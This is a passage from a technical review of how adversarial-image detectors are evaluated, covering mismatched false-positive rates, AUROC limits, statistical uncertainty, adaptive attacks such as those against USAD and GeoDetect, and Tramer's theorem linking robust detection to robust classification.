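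*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports such a mixed comparison for its unsupervised detector, AEAE. Like MagNet, AEAE uses an autoencoder to measure an image's rebuilding error and how much the classifier's probabilities change after rebuilding. It then fits an isolation forest to these two values from 400 clean images. The forest flags points that are easy to separate from the rest.

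Liu and colleagues say that AEAE has the highest average TPR, at 95.70%, and acknowledge that its FPR is relatively high. Their table gives the average as 95.57%, and the nine rates in the table actually average 94.57%. LID's average is also wrong, by a larger amount:

| Detector | Average TPR as printed | Average of the nine rates | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEAE | 95.57% | 94.57% | 10.00% |
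| NIC | 81.51% | 81.51% | 10.08% |
| NSS | 70.43% | 70.44% | 6.56% |
| LID | 69.34% | 76.45% | 5.76% |
| KD+BU | 62.82% | 62.83% | 2.97% |
| Feature Squeezing | 25.99% | 25.99% | 5.07% |
| MagNet | 7.19% | 7.19% | 0.77% |

Correcting both averages cuts AEAE's lead over LID from 26 points to 18. The two detectors are still compared at different FPRs, 10% for AEAE and 5.76% for LID. AEAE caught every image from six of the nine attacks, and might have done so at a lower FPR. It caught between 81% and 86% of images from DeepFool and the two CW attacks, and would probably miss more of them with a stricter threshold. Even so, AEAE has both a higher detection rate and a lower FPR than LID on the CW attacks, where LID's FPR was 15% and 19%.

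Only NIC has nearly the same average FPR as AEAE, and AEAE leads in that comparison by 13 points. Liu and colleagues call AEAE "obviously superior" to NIC in FPR as well, but the difference is 0.08 points. They tested AEAE on 100 clean images, so one image would change its FPR by a full point. Ten false alarms in 100 would be compatible with a true FPR anywhere from about 5.5% to 17%.

Matching the FPR wouldn't be enough to make the results in this table comparable. The results for the six older detectors are identical to those of Aldahdooh and colleagues, who used a small network with an accuracy of 89.11%. Liu and colleagues ran AEAE on a DenseNet with an accuracy of 94.84%. AEAE's 13-point lead over NIC could therefore be partly due to differences in the classifier or the attacked images.

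Researchers who have the detectors' scores can easily avoid this problem. They can set every detector's threshold to flag the same share of a separate set of clean images, then check how many clean test images each one flags. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) fixes the FPR at 10% for every detector and suggests choosing the level to suit the application. However, the paper's text defines TPR as the share of flagged inputs that were attacked, which is precision. If a detector catches half of the attacks at a 10% FPR on a balanced test set, its TPR is 50% but its precision is 83%, so anyone reusing the benchmark should check which one the code computes.

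### A high AUROC with few attacks caught

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) scores detectors by AUROC but warns that this measure is not ideal when attacked and clean inputs differ greatly in frequency. If attacks are rare, a usable detector needs a very low false positive rate, and the low-false-positive part of the ROC curve contributes little to the area under it.

*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a case from a related problem, detecting machine-written text. One detector had an AUROC of 0.89 on a task but caught less than 20% of the machine-written texts at an FPR of 1%.

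That detector was not a freak. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines the detection rate at every FPR:

| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 54% | 28% | 9% |
| 95% | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 58% |

A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still miss half of the attacks at an FPR of 1%. This figure assumes that its scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance. Real scores rarely do, so the actual miss rate can be higher or lower.

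The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the detector with an AUROC of 99% and a threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs catches about 830 of the 1,000 attacks in a million inputs. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, or about 12 for every attack it catches. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern for detectors that check whether an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Several had a high AUROC but would produce mostly false alarms at a low attack rate. Precision also changed threefold with the share of harmless inputs that looked like attacks, so the mix of clean inputs matters as well as their number.

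FPR at 95% TPR is the share of clean images a detector flags when it catches 95% of adversarial examples. In Granese and colleagues' strict test on CIFAR-10, NSS had the best result but still flagged 66.1% of clean images, while LID flagged 81.8%. Feature Squeezing beats MagNet by 1.8 points of AUROC, but MagNet flags fewer clean images, 69.7% against 73.6%. With gaps this small, the choice of measure can determine which detector ranks higher.

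### How large a gain has to be

Even when two detectors are tested with the same attacks, images and FPR, a small difference between them may be due to chance. *NeuroTrace* uses 200 clean and 200 attacked test inputs for each attack on CIFAR-10, so one input changes the accuracy by 0.25 points. If a detector catches 190 of 200 attacked inputs, its measured TPR is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. With 1,000 successful attacks, as in *Learning to Verify*, the interval would narrow to 93.5% to 96%.

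AUROC has the same problem. For a true value of 95%, measured on 200 clean and 200 adversarial inputs, the margin of error is about 2.2 points by a standard approximation. Measuring a low FPR takes even more clean inputs. With 200 clean inputs, an FPR of 1% means two false alarms, and an FPR of 0.1% can't be measured.

When two detectors are tested on the same images, the cases on which they disagree are more informative than two separate confidence intervals. Suppose A catches 190 of 200 attacked images and B catches 184, a gap of three percentage points. If A caught six images that B missed and B caught none that A missed, two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. If A caught eight that B missed and B caught two that A missed, the gap would be the same, but equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven about 11%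 of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a table of averages, but they could if papers published each detector's decision on each image.

Results also vary with training, and using more test images doesn't reduce that variation. To measure it, researchers can train the same detector several times with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and other random choices. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* reports the mean and standard error over three seeds, which also change the selection of test examples. Three runs are better than one but still give a rough estimate. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about two when there are many runs.

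Results can vary greatly between runs when the attack is new to the detector. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests detectors of malicious network traffic, leaving one family of attacks out of the training data each time and allowing an FPR of 1%. One neural network caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic with one random seed and 0.0% with each of the other four, so its mean of about 18% is not close to the result of any run. A random forest, which is built from many decision trees, caught 80.8% to 85.1% of unseen port scans with two seeds and 22.9% to 25.9% with the other three. Two teams that each trained this random forest once could therefore report 85% and 23% without either making a mistake.

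## What must a comparison assume about the attacker's knowledge?

Almost every result so far comes from attacks that target the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too. The detector's AUROC can then fall from nearly 100% to well below chance, and the ranking of two detectors can also reverse.

### What the attacker knows about the detector

In most tests the attacker has full access to the classifier. What varies is the attacker's knowledge of the detector:

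- **None.** The attacker is oblivious and attacks the classifier as if it stood alone.
- **Its type.** The attacker knows, for example, that the system uses LID, but not the weights, threshold or reference images.
- **All of it.** The attacker can compute the detector's score for any image.

Supervision is a separate matter, because it concerns what the defender knows about the attack. All four combinations occur:

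| Detector | Attack ignores the detector | Attack takes the detector into account |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacked images | LID tested on its training attack | The verifier in *Learning to Verify* |
| Trained on clean images only | LID with a one-class SVM, tested on PGD | USAD, a test for batches of images |

Testing a supervised detector on its training attack assumes that the attacker will keep using a method the defender already has examples of. Training on clean images removes that assumption, but a test on standard attacks still assumes that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. Goibert and colleagues' clean-only comparison makes this assumption because it uses standard attacks that target only the classifier. Removing supervision therefore doesn't make a test adaptive, and neither does testing on unseen attacks or requiring a detector to catch every attack in a fixed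 set, as Granese and colleagues do.

The distinction matters because many detectors that did well against oblivious attackers later failed against adaptive ones, as Tramèr (2022) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

### An equally hard attack for each detector

A fair adaptive comparison needs a separate attack for each detector. Suppose researchers make three sets of attacked images and measure these AUROCs:

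| Detector | Attack on the classifier only | Attack also aimed at A | Attack also aimed at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 85% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The fair comparison is A's 40% against B's 60%, which gives B a lead of 20 points. If the researchers who propose B test both detectors on the images aimed at A, they will report a lead of 40 points. If they test only against an oblivious attacker, A will lead by five points.

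The attacks also need the same perturbation budget and similar effort, measured in steps, restarts and settings tried. An attacker keeps whatever works best, so extra attempts can only make a detector look worse. Equal effort is hard to guarantee because different detection scores require different attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attacks, relies mainly on a standard set of attacks and says that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". Researchers also have little incentive to attack their own detector as hard as they attack its rivals.

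Researchers also have to decide what counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose they attack 100 images against each of two systems. With detector C, 90 images fool the classifier and 30 of those also get past the detector. With detector D, 40 fool the classifier and 20 of those get past. C looks better if researchers count only the images that fool the classifier, because it misses 33% of them while D misses 50%. D looks better if they count all 100 images, because only 20 get through the whole system, compared with 30 for C.

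### A verifier that trains on attacks against itself

In *Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, researchers attacked every detector in the main comparison on its own score, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Their detector, which they call signature-guided verification, adds a second network, the verifier, that starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it to give the correct label to attacked images, including ones meant to mislead the verifier itself. The score is

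A(x) = 1 − the verifier's probability for the classifier's label.

If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. The "signatures" are patterns of internal activity typical of each class. The researchers use them only in training, to produce harder examples.

The AUROCs under attacks aimed at each detector were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
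|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 80.8% | 79.9% |
| Logistic regression on internal activity | 3.0% | 8.3% | 37.0% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.6% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Energy, computed from all the classifier's raw outputs | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest class probability | 2.7% | 9.1% | 1.6% |

Here, an AUROC of 3% means that the attacker made the altered images score as cleaner than almost all the clean ones. In an oblivious test, the same AUROC would suggest a useful score with the wrong sign. Reversing the score wouldn't fix the detector here, because an attacker who knew about the change could push the scores the other way.

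The verifier and the baselines faced comparable attacks but were not trained comparably. When the researchers removed the adaptive training from their verifier, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, about the same as the baselines. Nearly all of the verifier's 76-point lead there therefore comes from training on attacks against itself, and the paper describes no such training for the baselines. Training another copy of the classifier in the same way and computing the energy score from it would show whether the verifier's score is any better. The signatures don't explain the lead, since removing them raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 79.10% to 83.24%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

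A detector can also lead by this much and still miss many attacks. With thresholds that flagged 5.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the verifier missed 57.23% of successful attacks. The researchers checked that the attacks worked. Between 96.4% and nearly 100% reached their target label, and none exceeded its budget.

Under a CW-style attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, the verifier missed 95.63% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, flagging them slightly less often than clean ones. On STL-10 it missed only 37.60%. The verifier had trained only on L∞ attacks, which may explain the poor result on CIFAR-10, but image size could explain some of the difference between the datasets. The L∞ budget used in training allows an L2 change of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, well below 3.0. STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same L∞ budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2, which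 is more than 3.0.

### Testing a batch of images at a time

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, from June, take a different approach. Their detector decides whether a whole batch of images differs from a set of clean reference images. It makes two comparisons:

- Variance discrepancy (VD) measures whether the images' features are more or less spread out than those of the clean images.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds random noise to each image many times and measures how its features respond.

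USAD combines the two. It sets its threshold without using attacked images. It mixes the batch with the reference images and splits them at random many times to measure how large a difference can arise by chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD and each of its parts against standard PGD and against versions aimed at the measure under test. The budget was 4/255, the false alarm rate was 5%, and every image in a test batch was attacked. The shares of attacked batches detected were:

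| Measure | 10 images, standard PGD | 10 images, adaptive PGD | 50 images, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

With ten images, VD leads PCD by 51 points against standard PGD but trails it by 20 against an adaptive attacker. A reader who saw only the standard test would choose VD, the worse of the two when attackers know the detector. The adaptive test doesn't include the rival batch detectors used in the main comparison, so it can't show whether USAD would keep its lead over them.

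In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues did include a rival, PFD, which tests one image at a time. They used an adaptive CW attack and changed only the part that depended on the detector. PFD caught 0% of the attacked images, while PCD and USAD caught 41.5% and 44.8% of batches of 50. The attack was well matched across detectors, but rates for single images and batches aren't directly comparable, because combining many weak signals can produce a strong one. Suppose a detector catches only 10% of attacked images and flags 1% of clean ones. If the errors are independent, a rule that flags a batch of 50 when the detector flags at least three images would catch 89% of fully attacked batches and flag 1.4% of clean ones. A fairer test would give PFD a batch rule too. Counting flagged images wouldn't have helped at the threshold used here, since PFD flagged none of the attacked images, but its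 scores for those images might still have differed from its scores for clean ones.

USAD caught every batch of 50 in one adaptive test and fewer than half in the other. The CW attack made much smaller changes, with an average L2 size of 0.072, whereas a budget of 4/255 allows up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image. Two figures are therefore not comparable just because a results table labels both "adaptive".

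The detection rate of a batch test also depends on the attacker's share of the traffic. USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 images when five images in each were attacked with standard PGD at a budget of 8/255. When one image was attacked, it flagged 5%, no more than its false alarm rate.

### An attacker who lacks only the reference images

In *GeoDetect* (July 2026), Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues apply older scores such as LID to vision-language models. They state that their adaptive attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and how the defender sets the threshold, but not which clean images the detector will use for reference. Stating this makes their results easier to interpret.

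One of their scores is the average distance to an image's ten nearest clean neighbours (k-NN). Another is LID, with a logistic regression that they train on clean and attacked images. For attacks on the images in Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the AUROCs were:

| Model | k-NN, standard | k-NN, adaptive | LID, standard | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a convolutional network | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
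| CLIP with a vision transformer | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |

k-NN is better on all four models in the standard test, but LID is better on three of them in the adaptive test. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust under adaptive attacks. That is too generous for k-NN on ALBEF and TCL, where it does barely better than chance, and for LID on the CLIP vision transformer. LID also has the advantage of weights learned from attacked images.

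Some of the adaptive results suggest that the attack was too weak. Against another kind of attack on ALBEF, LID's AUROC rose from 74.26% in the standard test to 89.83% in the adaptive one. More knowledge can't hurt an attacker, who can always use the standard attack instead, so the lower figure is the more cautious estimate. For ALBEF and TCL, the adaptive test also used batches of 32 images instead of 64, and half as many neighbours for LID. That change may account for part of the rise, and for part of the falls in the table.

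The paper compares GeoDetect with a rival, MCM, on standard attacks, but its main adaptive test covers only k-NN and LID. The adaptive test measures how much performance GeoDetect loses, not whether it would still outperform a rival under an equally strong adaptive attack.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Even a careful adaptive test can miss a stronger attack. Tramèr showed how to check a claim of robustness without running any attack, by working out what else would have to be true if the claim were correct.

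Treat the classifier and detector as one system that gives each image either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives x the correct label and doesn't reject it.
2. For every image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

Tramèr's theorem states that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2. Given an image z, the new classifier runs the original system and uses its label if it gives one. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

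To see why this works, suppose an attacker has changed x into z, and z is at most ε/2 from x.

1. If the system accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x.
2. If the system rejects z, the search must succeed. The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of z, and the system accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted image w instead of x. But w is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so w is at most ε from x.
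4. The system accepts w, and within ε of x it gives only correct labels to images it accepts. The label of w is therefore correct.

The halving comes from the third step, because both the attacker and the search move the image. With ε = 8, the attacker can move it by 4 and the search by another 4, and the result is still within 8 of x, where the detector is reliable. If the attacker could move it by 5, the search would also need a radius of 5 to be sure of reaching x. It might then find an accepted image 10 away from x, where the detector's guarantee doesn't apply.

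Error-correcting codes have the same property, because a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. This detector may reject more clean images, however.

The best defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier guarantees the right label on 39% of images at 4/255, and a separately developed detector guarantees a correct label or a rejection on 37% at 8/255.

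### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier reaches 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the second is that a detector reaches 90% at 8/255. Experts would have doubted the first claim at once, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at 4/255 at the time. By the theorem, the second claim implies a classifier just as good as the one in the first, even though it looks more modest because detection seems easier.

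To apply this to real papers, Tramèr needed robust accuracy, which few of them report. He used a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − FPR − share of attacks missed − classifier's error on clean images.

For example, Raghuram and colleagues' detector flagged at most 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4. Their classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. Together, these error rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%.

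Of the 14 detector papers he checked, 12 implied a classifier better than the best of the time. They include several of the baselines in this field:

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied classifier at half that budget | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
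| Kernel density with uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Odds-testing | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Odds-testing is one of the two exceptions. Tramèr describes the other 12 as far beyond the best classifiers. That fits most of them, but one ImageNet detector implied only 7% where the best classifier had 5%. The estimate is conservative, so the true gaps may be larger.

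### The same check in 2026

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so a claim that looked impossible then might be believable now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 RobustBench classifiers for CIFAR-10 in July. The most robust had an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255.

No record at exactly 4/255 is available to compare with Tramèr's example, but that classifier's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those two figures, and linear interpolation gives about 84%. A classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255 would therefore probably still set a record, though by a smaller margin than the 11 points of 2022. The same applies to a detector with 90% accuracy at 8/255.

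Some published detectors still clearly fail the check. The Mahalanobis results imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The record at 8/255 is 75.28%, and no known classifier can beat that at 10/255, because a larger budget can only help the attacker. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* implies 76% at 5/255 on ImageNet. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports a record of 62.12% at 4/255, which is easier to defend against.

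For other detectors, the current records don't settle the matter. NIC's 96% at 2/255 is above the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list, about 95.2%. But the classifiers on that list were built to resist perturbations of 8/255, and one built for 2/255 might lose less clean accuracy. Kernel density with uncertainty implies 43% at an L2 budget of 1.35, while the nearest record is 87.28% at a budget of 0.5.

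The records may be slightly too high. The CIFAR-10 record comes from *MeanSparse*, a method that blocks small variations in a trained network's features and raised that classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. The *MeanSparse* paper acknowledges that the method hides gradients from the attack and that adaptive attacks lower its accuracy a little. Correcting for this would make the old detector claims look even less plausible.

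Human performance gives another limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people would label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because some attacks change an image so much that people misread it too. It also forecasts that classifier accuracy will level off near 90% as classifiers get larger. The attacked images came from a classifier with the same 73.71% accuracy at 8/255, so a detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that outperforms people.

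### Which claims the theorem covers

The classifier in the theorem is far too slow to use. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has about nine options within 4/255, so the classifier would have to search roughly 10²⁹³¹ images. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled out such a slow classifier beating all the fast ones, but he argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector.

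A more important limit is that the theorem concerns robustness against every possible change within the budget. Most of the 14 papers had tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. A detector that catches 99% of standard PGD images implies nothing about classifiers unless someone takes the 99% to cover an attacker who adapts. The published numbers for a detector that fails the check can therefore still be correct for the attacks tested, but they almost certainly don't hold for every attack.

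The check can also support a claim. In *Learning to Verify*, the CIFAR-10 classifier's error was 7.02%, the false positive rate was 5.55%, and the verifier missed 57.23% of L∞ attacks. Tramèr's estimate gives a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. Classifiers passed that level long ago, so the result is believable, although a stronger attack could still lower the estimate.

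The same calculation doesn't work for AUROC, which doesn't fix a threshold, and Tramèr left out papers that reported only AUROC. The theorem also doesn't cover USAD's results, which concern batches rather than single images, or Goibert and colleagues' lead over LID, which they measured in AUROC on one set of PGD images. The theorem doesn't contradict that lead, but it doesn't show that the lead would hold against an attacker who targeted each detector in turn.
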